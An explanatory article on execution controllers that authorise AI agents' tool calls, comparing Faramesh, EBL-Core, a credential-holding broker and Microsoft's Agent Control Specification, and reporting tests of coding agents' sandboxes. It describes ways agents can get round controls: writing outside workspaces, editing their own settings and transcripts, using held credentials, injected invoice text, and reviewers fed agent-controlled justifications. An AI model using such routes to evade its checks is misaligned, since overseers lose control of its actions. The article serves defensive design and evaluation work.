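# Execution control for AI agents: governing actions without reasoning about goals

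## What is execution control, and how does it differ from agent planning?

Execution control is the practice of deciding, outside an AI agent, whether each action the agent proposes may take effect. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the model's proposed actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. The agent plans by choosing which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. An execution controller is a component outside the model that only permits, refuses or defers each proposed action. It uses the action itself, a set of fixed rules (the policy) and recorded state, such as the day's earlier transfers, and does not need information about the agent's goal.

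Such a component is needed because agents can now issue refunds, change cloud infrastructure and manage credentials (Fatmi, 2026). In *Faramesh*, which describes a controller of the same name, Fatmi argues that manual approvals and audits cannot keep pace with these agents, since people review actions more slowly than agents propose them. Software can check a rule as fast as an agent can act, but it can only check what somebody managed to write down as a rule. Much of the dispute about execution control concerns how much such rules can cover.

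### One turn of an agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that acts for one user through tools such as `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. Suppose the assistant can also read the user's inbox, and the user writes, "Pay the plumber's invoice from this morning and let her know."

The software around the model assembles a text containing the user's request, a description of each tool and the results of earlier steps, here the invoice. The model then produces more text, including a tool call, which is a structured request to act. This tool call names the transfer tool and gives two arguments, the plumber's account and $250. The model has no connection to the bank, so the software parses the tool call, finds the matching function and sends the payment order with credentials it holds on the user's behalf. The software appends the bank's response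 to the text and runs the model again. This time the model proposes an email to the plumber. The loop stops when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

Planning for that turn ends when the model finishes writing the tool call. At that point the $250 is only text, and the software can still discard it harmlessly. Execution begins when the software sends the order to the bank. The simplest agents only parse the call before executing it, so whatever the model proposes happens. An execution controller operates between planning and execution. Fatmi splits the turn into proposal, authorization and execution, treating the proposal as reversible and untrusted and the execution as irreversible.

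Planning and execution alternate throughout a task. The bank's answer is added to the text from which the model plans its next step. A refusal from the controller may be added too, and the model might then propose a smaller transfer or ask the user for advice. The agent crosses the boundary between planning and execution once per tool call, perhaps hundreds of times in a long task, and the controller has to check every call.

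### What the controller receives

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. P is a record of the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π is a set of declarative rules. The output D is ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE, and L is a signed log entry. No model runs inside the function, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. The inputs include neither the user's goal nor the agent's plan. Faramesh also takes the system's state as an input, and it removes the agent's justifications and reasoning before applying any rules.

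An execution controller ignores the agent's reasoning because that reasoning can be unreliable. An agent that has read a malicious email may produce a fluent but false reason for a transfer, and a controller that gave weight to that reason would inherit the error. The wording of the reasoning also changes from one run to the next, even when the proposed action stays the same. Whatever the reason for the transfer, $250 leaves the account. The drawback is that some actions comply with every rule but serve a harmful purpose, and this kind of controller will allow them.

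Ray gives the assistant three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Its total transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a fixed daily cap. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

To enforce the transfer cap, the controller keeps a daily total for each recipient and permits a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. If the cap is $500 and the plumber's total is already $300, the controller refuses a $250 transfer for her invoice because it would bring the total to $550, but it would permit a transfer of $150. The controller also needs a trusted clock to determine when each day ends. The revocation rule needs only one recorded fact, which changes when the user withdraws access, though someone still has to decide whether a transfer counts as sending.

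The personal-data rule is harder to evaluate. Checking whether the recipient is on the approved list is a simple lookup, but whether the email contains personal data depends on its meaning. An identity number has a recognisable pattern, but a sentence such as "she is off work again after the second operation" does not. Whether that sentence counts as personal data depends on who she is and whether the reader could tell. Ray thinks only a fallible judge can evaluate this part of the rule, where a judge is a model or person that decides whether an action fits a rule written in ordinary language. The judge can refuse an email that complies with the rule (a false block) or permit one that violates it (a miss).

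None of the three rules refers to a goal. To apply the personal-data rule, the judge needs the email's body and recipient, but not the assistant's reasons for writing it.

### Frameworks, filters and logs

Several other components sit close to an execution controller, and their names overlap. The $250 transfer helps to tell them apart.

| Role | Question it settles | When it acts | Its part in the $250 transfer |
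|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Which step comes next? | Before and between proposals | Offers the model the transfer tool and passes on the call |
| Identity and access management | Who may use this account? | When a program presents its credentials | Confirms that the assistant holds a valid credential |
| Content filter | Does this text contain forbidden material? | As text enters or leaves the model | Scans the invoice and the model's output |
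| Logging | What happened? | After the effect | Records that the money left |
| Execution controller | May this action run now? | Between proposal and effect | Adds $250 to the day's total and refuses if the sum exceeds the cap |

Fatmi draws some of these lines too sharply. Access control can take the particular action into account, but he describes identity and access management as deciding from identity and static permissions alone. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described users who would allow access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, or allow a change only if two people agreed to it, and explained how a program guarding the file could enforce such conditions. A system of that sort could also enforce a daily cap. The essential requirement is that something checks each transfer against the current total when it is requested.

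Content filters raise a similar naming problem. Fatmi describes them as checking the model's input and output text, and says they cannot control a call once it has passed. Ray's survey of what the field calls guardrails includes interceptors that allow or block a tool call before it runs, which are execution controllers under another name.

Agent frameworks are software that organises an agent's planning, including its prompts, memory, choice of tools and order of steps. Fatmi's boldest claim is that these frameworks, among which he names LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph, cannot refuse an execution once the model has proposed it, because everything they do happens earlier. This is not true of all frameworks. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software company meshIQ, describes frameworks that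 expose the tool call before it runs, through callbacks, a dedicated hook or a bare loop. A framework with such a hook can pause or refuse an action. In Basu's example, refunds below $100 go through, and anything larger waits until a person confirms it. He adds that some frameworks may offer no reliable way to intercept a call. Basu speaks for a vendor and doesn't say how many frameworks are of each kind.

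Fatmi is right, more narrowly, that putting steps in a sensible order does not authorise any of them, and that a framework whose developer leaves the hook empty will run any call it receives. Basu makes the related point that a $100 limit stated only in the prompt is an instruction, which the model may or may not follow. The distinction is therefore between roles, and a single product can both organise planning and control execution. A product controls execution if some part of it checks a tool call against a policy and returns a decision that the rest of the system must follow.

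The term "control plane" is used for both execution control and orchestration, so the label alone is not enough to tell them apart. Fatmi applies it to Faramesh, which authorises actions, but also lists "control-plane-as-a-tool" abstractions among the orchestration software he contrasts with Faramesh. Vendors also use the term for products that coordinate agents.

### Fifty years of reference monitors

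Operating system designers faced a version of this problem long ago. A shared computer runs programs that its operators have no reason to trust, written by people whose intentions they cannot establish. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted machines that could hold secret files and serve users with different clearances, some of whom wrote their own programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of the kinds its user may make, and did not try to detect hostile intentions. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), gives the monitor's purpose as "execution control" of users' programs and credits the idea to earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning.

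Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to be as trustworthy as the monitor. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, so that people can know it works in every case. A Honeywell system of the day failed these requirements whether its hardware or its supervisor program was considered the monitor. The hardware confined users' programs to their own memory, but the supervisor ran mostly with that check suspended. The supervisor itself had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. "Reference monitor" still means an enforcement mechanism that meets all three requirements, and whether any deployed agent controller does so is a separate question.

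The practice of separating rules from the mechanism that enforces them comes from the same period. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) describe the core of an operating system for a multiprocessor machine at Carnegie Mellon. Citing Brinch Hansen, they left decisions about how the system would be used to the people who would build on it. "Protection is a mechanism; security is a policy," they wrote, and they left out the notion of file ownership because building it in would have ruled out some kinds of secure system. In an agent controller, the mechanism intercepts the call, checks the records and returns a decision, while the policy sets the $500 cap. Whoever runs the assistant can lower the cap to $300 without changing the code that enforces it.

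Saltzer and Schroeder then set out eight design principles, some of which appear almost unchanged in the literature on agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object; for an agent, this means that every action with an outside effect passes through the controller. They also warn about relying on the remembered results of earlier checks. If a controller recorded in the morning that the assistant may send email, and still relied on that record after the user revoked access at noon, it would break the revocation rule. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it has been permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Designers apply similar reasoning when they make agent controllers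 fail closed, which means refusing or deferring an action when the controller cannot reach a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and cautioned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

Anderson's theory only partly applies to agents. The monitor it describes handled references such as reading or writing a file, for which a table of permissions is enough. Ray lists four ways in which agents are harder for the theory to handle: a fallible judge may have to evaluate the rule, the outside effect may be irreversible, a tool call can carry data of unlimited variety, and untrusted content can influence what the agent proposes.

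### Four kinds of information

Designers have responded by giving controllers more information than a table of permissions. Most disagreements about execution control are about how much more information controllers should have.

The narrowest designs use only the action and the recorded history, which are enough to enforce the transfer cap and the revocation rule. Faramesh and *Before the Tool Call* are both in this group.

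A controller can also use provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what influenced it. Suppose that a second email arrives an hour after the invoice and asks for payment to a new account. A transfer there may be well within the cap, but it is suspicious because the destination came from an email and not from the user. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a controller for such cases that checks a call against the user's authorization, the recorded origins of actions and an audited history of what has run. Calls follow their default path until the system has observed outside content that induces an action. After that, calls with side effects go to full review, and SARA escalates reading and querying only under certain conditions. SARA uses much more information than a spending cap does, but it does not count plans that the agent expresses in its own words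 as evidence.

A controller can also judge an action by its predicted consequences. A $250 payment today may stay within the cap but leave too little for tomorrow's rent, and no record of past transfers will show this. Ray discusses a family of controllers called shields, which screen a learned system's actions using a simplified model of its environment and a test that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Neither the model nor the test needs to include a goal. But if the model is wrong, the shield may allow an unsafe action or block a safe one.

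Purpose is the most contested of the four. *AIRGuard* (2026) treats an action with side effects as legitimate only when the task and the policy justify its target and expected effect. Text the agent reads during the task can inform its actions but cannot authorise them. Under this test, the assistant may pay the plumber because the user asked it to, but may not send the same sum to the electrician because nothing in the task calls for that payment. The cap would allow both payments. *AIRGuard* also uses the history of the run and how trusted each source is, so a single controller can combine several kinds of information.

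*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) goes further and examines the goals an agent sets for itself during a task. Its main example compares two runs that have the same task and tools and include the same call, which routes live traffic to whichever software the agent has selected. In the unsafe run, the agent has replaced its subgoal and selected software that nobody has reviewed. A check on each call alone accepts both runs, while the proposed system stops the unsafe one before that call, when the agent proposes the replacement subgoal.

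The example is decisive against a controller with no memory, but weaker against one that keeps records. If selecting the unreviewed software was itself a recorded action, a rule that bars live traffic to unreviewed software would block the call without referring to goals. Goal-checking might catch changes of course that no rule anticipated, but the controller would have to decide each time whether a new subgoal still serves the task. The task that *AIRGuard* relies on comes from the user, whereas subgoals come from the agent, so a controller that checks them has to take in what the agent states about its own aims, which Faramesh discards by design.

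## How does an execution controller decide on one action?

Faramesh, which Fatmi published in January 2026, is a useful example because he describes each step between the model's output and the outside effect, and reports measurements of a prototype. The controller rewrites a proposed action in a standard form, computes a short fingerprint of that form, applies the rules and records the decision. If the rules allow the action, the controller issues a signed permission valid only for that action. The tool should refuse to run any action that arrives without this permission.

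### From proposal to permission

A proposal may arrive as a structured tool call, a message in an agent protocol or plain text. The controller parses it, keeps the parts that affect execution and drops the agent's justification. It then converts the rest to a canonical form, a single representation that all equivalent requests are supposed to share. To do this, it fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The form has seven fields: the actor on whose behalf the action runs, the target system, the operation, the resource affected, the parameters, the blast radius (how widely the effect could spread) and the context, such as whether the environment is test or live.

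For the $250 transfer to the plumber, one agent framework might record the sum as a number called `amount` and another as text called `value`. A spending cap works only if the controller finds the sum in the same place and format every time.

The controller next passes the canonical form through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string, h. Even a one-character change to the text produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The controller uses h to identify the action from here on.

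The decision itself is a function of three inputs:

B(A, P, S) → PERMIT, DEFER or DENY

A is the canonical action, P is the set of policies in force, and S is the recorded state, which includes running totals, rate limits and approvals. DEFER suspends the action until something changes. If a person approves a deferred action, the approval goes into S and the controller evaluates the action again.

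Fatmi requires this function to be deterministic, so that the same A, P and S always give the same decision. The evaluator should therefore make no network requests or other lookups while it decides, and S must already contain every fact it needs. The same transfer may get a different decision tomorrow, after the daily total resets, but only because an input has changed, and an auditor can identify which one. The function must also fail closed. If a policy is missing, the state is unavailable or the evaluation takes too long, the result is DENY or, in some configurations, DEFER.

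Every decision adds one entry to an append-only record. The entry holds a sequence number, the hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the state, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous entry. That last hash links each entry to the one before it, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes will notice if anyone later alters or deletes an entry.

After a PERMIT, the controller signs a permission containing h with a private key, so the tool can check the signature but the agent cannot forge one. If the agent presents a permission for $250 with a request for $2,500, the request's hash does not match the one in the permission, and the tool refuses. A permission can also have an expiry time and a limit of one use, and an operator can revoke it before the agent uses it.

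### One email, three requests

Fatmi prints a short trace of the process. Three requests ask to send an email to a@x.com with the subject "hi" and the body "ok". They differ in the order of their fields, and one of them also has an empty metadata field and a stray space after "ok". The controller reduces all three to the same text:

`{"tool":"email.send","to":"a@x.com","subj":"hi","body":"ok"}`

All three therefore have the same hash, which begins 6f3c8c1a. Given version 12 of the policies and the state at that moment, the controller decides DEFER and records the decision as entry 17. An attempt to send the email without a permission fails. When Fatmi reruns the decision with the same inputs, the result is still DEFER, but a tightened policy and a changed state each give DENY. The trace ends without an approval or a sent email, so it does not show a permission being used.

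The canonical text in this trace lacks most of the seven fields, including the actor. If that text is taken literally, the same email from two users would have the same hash. Fatmi may have shortened the text for print, but a permission can only distinguish actions by the fields that go into the hash. Dropping the stray space is harmless in an email but not in a password, so someone has to decide which differences matter for each tool and field.

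Replay, Fatmi's term for running old decisions again, applies the rules to a recorded action without running the agent or touching any tool. A company that plans to lower its transfer cap from $500 to $300 can replay last month's transfers to see which ones the new cap would have blocked. The result is approximate, because blocking a transfer early in the day would have left a lower total for later transfers, and the agent might then have proposed something else.

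Replay needs data beyond the record, although Fatmi claims it doesn't. The record holds hashes, and nobody can recover an action or a state from its hash. Fatmi explains elsewhere that replay looks up the objects behind the hashes, so somebody must also store every canonical action, policy version and state snapshot. The record also contains decisions without their effects, so it can prove that the controller permitted an email but not that the tool sent it.

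### What the measurements cover

Faramesh Labs, which develops the system and employs Fatmi, produced all the published figures. The tests ran on one Apple M1 workstation with 32 GB of memory. The controller ran as a single Python process and kept its record on the same machine. The requests were synthetic and came from eight families of tools, including email, billing, databases and the command line. With 256 policies and a 64 KB state, the median decision took 2.24 ms, and 95% of decisions took no more than 9.61 ms. At the median, reduction to canonical form took 0.42 ms, policy evaluation 0.94 ms and recording 0.71 ms. One worker handled 7,800 actions a minute.

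These times are probably short enough, at least for an agent that sends emails or moves money, but they do not include collecting the state. The evaluator received S as input, whereas a deployed controller would have to obtain an up-to-date balance.

To test whether the controller fails closed, the company forced 200 timeouts and emergency stops, and the controller denied or deferred the action every time. Even if these had been a random sample of real faults, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. In the determinism test, 10,000 requests with the same meaning all produced one hash. A controller that reduced every request to the same text would pass too, so a fuller test would also check that requests with different effects get different hashes.

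The figure for bypassing is harder to interpret. Fatmi calls the boundary non-bypassable, and his attack tests support him. In 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly, 10,000 through a different software library and 10,000 that reused an old permission for a new action, none succeeded. Nor did any of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. But he also reports "coverage", which he defines as follows:

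coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid permission ÷ all execution attempts)

Coverage was 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts. Taken literally, the first figure means that seven in every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permission, which doesn't fit with the zeros. Fatmi attributes the shortfall from 1 in normal operation to faults injected by the test software and to deliberately malformed requests, and the larger shortfall with bypass attempts to test requests that never receive a permission.

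His explanation makes sense if the test software counted every attempt that lacked a permission, whether or not the tool ran it. In that case, the zeros are still valid, and coverage mostly reflects how many bad requests the testers sent. If those requests did run, the boundary failed to block them. The attack tests make the counting error more likely, but the printed definition describes requests that ran.

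Either way, the tool in these tests had been built to require a permission. Fatmi assumes that tools follow the controller's decisions, and he calls any path around the controller "non-conformant". Each deployment therefore has to ensure that the controller can't be bypassed, because installing it does not guarantee this.

### When are two requests the same action?

Fatmi excludes semantic interpretation from the system's scope, arguing that it would undermine determinism. But he also requires any two proposals with equivalent effects to reduce to the same canonical form, and it's hard to see how a controller could do this without interpreting what the proposals mean.

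In his own example, three requests are supposed to become the same action, the deployment of payments to production. They are the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production," a call to a `deploy` tool with the environment `prod`, and a call with the action `release` and the environment `production`.

A lookup table can handle the two structured calls. It maps `release` to `deploy` and `prod` to `production`, and it gives the same answer every time. The table still relies on interpretation, which a person did in advance by deciding that the words in each pair mean the same thing. Mapping `release` to `deploy` would be a mistake in a company where releasing a version and deploying it are separate steps.

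The English sentence is harder to handle because no table can list every way of asking for a deployment. A fixed grammar would recognise only the phrasings its designer foresaw. A language model would recognise many more, but its answers can vary between runs and it can be misled by the text it reads, and the design was meant to keep those weaknesses out of the decision. Fatmi's list of test variations includes reordered fields, synonyms, explicit defaults and alternative tool formats, but not free text.

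The requirement can be impossible to meet even for structured requests. The command line is among the eight tool families in the tests, and two scripts that look nothing alike can delete the same files. By a standard result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. The requirement can therefore be met only for a limited set of operations with well-defined parameters, such as transfers, refunds and deployments.

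If the table has no entry for `prod-eu`, a rule that forbids deployments to `production` will not block a deployment to `prod-eu`. If the table treats different actions as the same, permission for one will also allow the other. Refusing anything unrecognised limits the damage from a missing entry, but does not protect against actions being wrongly merged.

Fatmi also overstates what the canonical form can distinguish. He argues that it lets a controller tell a routine notification from a bulk mailing when both use the same email call. But the parser drops the agent's justification, and none of the seven fields records a purpose, so the controller can only separate the two by something visible in the request, such as the number of recipients.

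Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, avoid much of this difficulty by making narrower claims. Their specification, EBL-Core, sets out what must be true before an AI system's proposed action is authorized to run. It treats two actions as equivalent only if their canonical representations match under a published profile, which lists the fields that matter. It applies only after a person or program has turned the user's words into a structured statement of intent, so the controller does not interpret natural language. That person or program can still misread the user, and EBL-Core does not guarantee that the statement is correct.

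### Two identical payments

Faramesh also uses the hash to stop duplicates. An agent that gets no reply to a payment request may send it again, and several agents may propose the same payment at once. Once an action has run, the controller marks its hash as consumed and does not run another request with that hash unless a policy allows repetition. In a test with a million duplicate requests spread over 64 workers, none ran twice.

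But suppose the plumber visits on Monday and again on Thursday, and charges $100 each time. The two payments have the same actor, account, recipient and amount. Fatmi's seven fields include no request number or other unique identifier, so unless the context differs, the hashes match and the controller treats Thursday's payment as a duplicate. Because the mark is permanent, it would treat next month's rent as a duplicate too. A policy can declare transfers repeatable, but then an agent that resends a request after a lost reply pays the plumber twice.

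*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) limits each approval to one use but lets the same action be approved again. Its broker acts only on a signed certificate from a separate approval system, and each certificate contains a number that the broker accepts only once. The plumber's two visits would lead to two certificates, so both payments would go through. The broker reserves the number before it obtains credentials for the action or attempts it. If it crashes and cannot tell whether the action happened, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. EBL-Core similarly issues a separate grant for each approved action, and successful use changes the grant's status from issued to consumed.

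However, single-use numbers do not settle whether the second payment is legitimate. An agent that loses the reply to its first payment can ask for a new certificate, and if the approval system agrees, the plumber receives $200 for one visit. Telling a second visit from a repeated request requires a fact about the world, such as the invoice number. If the payment's parameters included that number, even Faramesh would handle both cases correctly, because two invoices would give two different hashes and a repeated request would give the same one. The controller would then depend on where the number came from, since an agent that made up a new invoice number could pay the same bill twice.

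### Between the decision and the effect

A decision can also go out of date before the action runs. With the $500 cap and the plumber's total at $300, two transfers to her might arrive together, one for $150 and one for $120. Each is within the cap when checked against the recorded total, but together they raise the total to $570. The duplicate check does not catch this because the different amounts produce different hashes.

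Faramesh partly defends against this. A permission includes the policy version and a hash of the state, and the tool rejects the permission if either has changed. This would stop the second transfer if the tool checks the state, makes the payment and updates the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise both transfers can pass the check before either changes the total. Fatmi accepts that ruling out such races entirely would mean locking the whole state during each action, which he rejects because other actions would have to wait.

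EBL-Core requires an indivisible step, in which the last check, the consumption of the grant and the protected effect behave as if they happened at a single instant. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company in Chengdu, built a prototype that covers one type of financial transfer. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. This shows that the rule can be implemented, but the prototype kept its grants in the memory of one program, and a payment system spread over several machines would be a much harder test.

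The Sovereign Execution Broker instead rechecks the system's state just before it acts. In He and Yu's example, an agent obtains a certificate to open a firewall port for part of a company's network. Before the agent uses the certificate, somebody shuts that part of the network down. The broker fetches the current settings, compares them with the ones the approval was based on, and refuses because they differ by more than the permitted amount.

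Rechecking the current state takes time. He and Yu, who work at OpenKedge.io, the project behind the broker, ran 5,000 trials on each of two platforms. The broker added a median of 28.2 ms to a change in Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, and 136.9 ms to a firewall change in Amazon's cloud. Of the 136.9 ms, reading the current settings took 85.3 ms and obtaining temporary credentials took 46.7 ms. Checking the certificate and matching it to the request took 0.28 ms. The tests differ too much from Fatmi's to support a ranking, but they suggest that applying rules takes little time and that most of the delay comes from reading the current state and obtaining credentials.

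A strict comparison also blocks harmless actions. When He and Yu allowed no difference between the old and new settings, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, where the background changes included edits to labels and descriptions. A loose comparison can miss a change that matters. The new reading may also be out of date, because cloud services can take a while to report a change.

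Revocation also has a delay. The broker checks with a central service every five seconds to see whether approvals are still valid. In the tests, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start refusing every request after a revocation. The assistant in Ray's example must send nothing after users revoke its access, but it could keep sending for about that long. If the broker cannot reach the service, it relies on the last result for up to five seconds and then refuses all requests.

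### Who supplies the facts

Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Control Specification on June 2 as a portable standard for runtime controls. The standard relies on the host, the program that runs the agent, to collect state. Microsoft's introduction to the standard gives the example of an access token for the messaging service Slack, which is safe while the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A controller that checks only who holds the token cannot distinguish these two situations. The host therefore sends a snapshot of the state with every request, which can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of what the agent has read and any approvals.

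The host can request a decision at eight points: when a session starts and ends, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. The check before a tool call is execution control in the strict sense, while content filters usually run at several of the other points. In Microsoft's example, a rule checked before the tool call stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, and a Python program and a Node program that load the same rule get the same decision.

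Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the documentation for the preview version, describes the decision software as stateless, deterministic and fail-closed. Because the software is stateless, it stores nothing between requests, so it can enforce the $500 cap only if the host includes the plumber's total in every snapshot. If the host has failed to record an earlier transfer, the software will allow a later one that it should have refused. Failing closed does not prevent this, because it applies to errors in the software, and an incomplete snapshot can still be valid input.

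This design is less deterministic than Faramesh. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide to the code, allows classifiers and language models to add evidence before the rules run. The same evidence always leads to the same verdict, but a language model may produce different evidence about the same email on two occasions. The design also has more kinds of verdict. Besides allowing, denying or escalating an action, the software can let it proceed with a warning, or return an altered version for the host to use, such as a text with sensitive details removed. In Faramesh, any change that alters the canonical form creates a new action with a new hash, which needs its own decision.

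EBL-Core requires more facts than any of the others. Its inputs include the user's structured intent, which has a field for purpose, and any evidence the policies require, such as an approval. Each piece of required evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence, and the action goes ahead only if every piece is valid. Policy has two layers, and the everyday layer can add restrictions to the root layer but cannot remove any. The decision does take purpose into account, using the field that a trusted party filled in beforehand. The controller checks whether the action stays within the stated intent and does not read the agent's reasoning to infer its goal.

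| Controller | Where it intercepts | State it sees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | After the agent has made its proposal and before the tool runs | A prepared snapshot of totals, limits and approvals | Tools obey its decisions |
| EBL-Core | When authority is issued, and again when it is used | Structured intent, evidence, context and time | The intent is correct, the tool does what it declares, and no other route to the effect exists |
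| Sovereign Execution Broker | At the call that changes the infrastructure, which it makes with temporary credentials | The certificate, plus the current settings of the resource | Agents hold no credentials of their own for such changes, and the platform refuses everyone else |
| Agent Control Specification | At eight points around the model and its tools | Whatever the host puts in the snapshot | The host asks every time, reports fully and obeys the verdict |

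He and Yu tested their broker against nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and it refused all 9,000. Those results hold under the assumptions in the table's last column. An agent that had kept an old password for the cloud account could make its changes directly, without sending the broker a request.

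## What makes the controller independent of the agent?

A controller is independent only if the agent can neither bypass nor change it. This depends on where the controller runs and who holds the credentials. Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, applied to a deployment, are that every outside effect passes through the controller, that the agent cannot alter the controller, its rules or its records, and that the controller is small and clear enough for someone to check.

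### Four places to put a rule

The prompt is the easiest place to put the $500 daily cap on transfers, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that a rule there meets none of Anderson's three requirements. The model might not follow the rule, and because it reads the rule together with emails and web pages, text in an invoice can override it. Nobody can establish by inspecting a neural network that it will always comply. Developers can train models to prioritize some instructions over others, which Li and colleagues say partly meets the first requirement but neither of the other two.

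The rule could instead be a few lines of ordinary code that run inside the agent's process before each transfer. No wording in an invoice can change how that code adds up the day's transfers. But the code runs with the same rights as the agent's tools, so a tool that can edit files may be able to change the daily total or the setting that turns the check on. Li and colleagues rate such checks as both non-bypassable and tamper-proof, but that is too generous for a real deployment because they grade only the mechanism and not the system around it.

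A controller that runs as a separate process, under its own account, is better protected. The operating system stops the agent from writing to the controller's memory and files, unless the agent has administrator rights. But if the agent's process holds the bank password, the agent can pay the plumber without the controller's approval.

The remaining option is a service that alone holds the credentials, like He and Yu's broker. The assistant sends its request to the service, which applies the cap and signs in to the bank. If the assistant contacts the bank directly, the bank refuses. The assistant may still be able to get the payment made another way, such as by emailing the user's accountant to ask for it. The service also has to apply its own rules, because a service that carries out every request protects only the password.

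| Where the rule is | Can the agent act without it? | Can the agent alter it? | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Yes, if the model does not comply | Text that the model reads can override it | No |
| In the agent's process | Yes, if another tool has the same effect | Yes, if a tool can edit the code, settings or records | Yes, but the surrounding software matters too |
| In a separate process | Yes, if the agent holds credentials | Only with administrator rights or through a flaw in the operating system | Yes, if it is small |
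| In a service that alone holds the credentials | Only by another route to the same effect | Only with administrator rights or through a flaw in the operating system | Yes, though there is more code to check |

### Three command-line agents

Li and colleagues tested where the boundaries lie in three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). They claim that the model's output runs with the user's full authority by default, which their title likens to Ring 0, the most privileged level at which a processor runs code. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They found that 65 were missing and only 11 worked in essentially the same way. They classed another 26 as degraded, meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model complying or on a check that doesn't cover every path.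 They based 84 of the 116 verdicts on analysis of documentation and design, and tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments.

The experiments used three kinds of run. In scripted runs, a program issued the tool calls in place of the model, so only the surrounding software could stop an action. In real-model runs, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions in all three products. In monitor runs, a script acted as the agent and the model decided whether to approve its actions. Comparing scripted and real-model runs shows whether an agent stayed within a limit because something enforced it or because the model happened not to cross it.

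Network access is the clearest case. In scripted runs, the agent could reach an internal server under all three products. When the model chose the actions, the agent reached the server in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none of five under Claude Code. The model never tried to reach it in the Claude Code runs, so someone who watched only those runs might wrongly conclude that the product blocked access. Li and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools that each product gives the model, though they did not test these separately.

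The limits on where an agent may write files were also incomplete. In the mode that skips permission checks, the scripted agent could write outside its workspace under all three products. Gemini CLI refused some of these writes even in that mode, but the file still ended up outside the workspace in all five runs with the model, including four where Gemini CLI had first refused. Users have to choose this mode, and the more cautious modes offer more protection. In those modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

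In one experiment, the model's behaviour made up for a missing check. Another program changed a file while the agent was working on it, and most of the tools would have overwritten the change. The model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs, but a different model might not.

The agents' records were also poorly protected. In the mode without permission checks, all three products let the agent write to its own settings file, although the experiment did not establish whether the changes took effect. Two let the agent rewrite its own session transcript, and all three loaded altered transcripts without checking them. In one test, the agents accepted a false time in all 15 runs. The clock and running total used to enforce a daily cap therefore have to be kept where the agent cannot change them.

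Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model review actions. Li and colleagues tested these reviewers with faulty or missing replies, and all ten combinations blocked the action, so the reviewers fail closed. But both reviewers receive text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI's also receives the agent's justification, which Faramesh removes. Li and colleagues did not test whether such text could cause a reviewer to approve a harmful action.

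The results apply to one model, specific product versions and unattended runs. With five runs per setting, even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%. The scripted runs are firmer evidence because they do not depend on a model's behavior.

### Least privilege

In May, national cyber agencies had warned about several of these weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Its central principle is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires.

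The agencies ask developers to give every agent its own identity and keys, and to deny access to any agent missing from a trusted register. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, they want systems to check permissions at each use, not only at start-up. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs.

In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If it could write only where updates are installed, the deletion would fail without any controller having to work out what the insider wanted.

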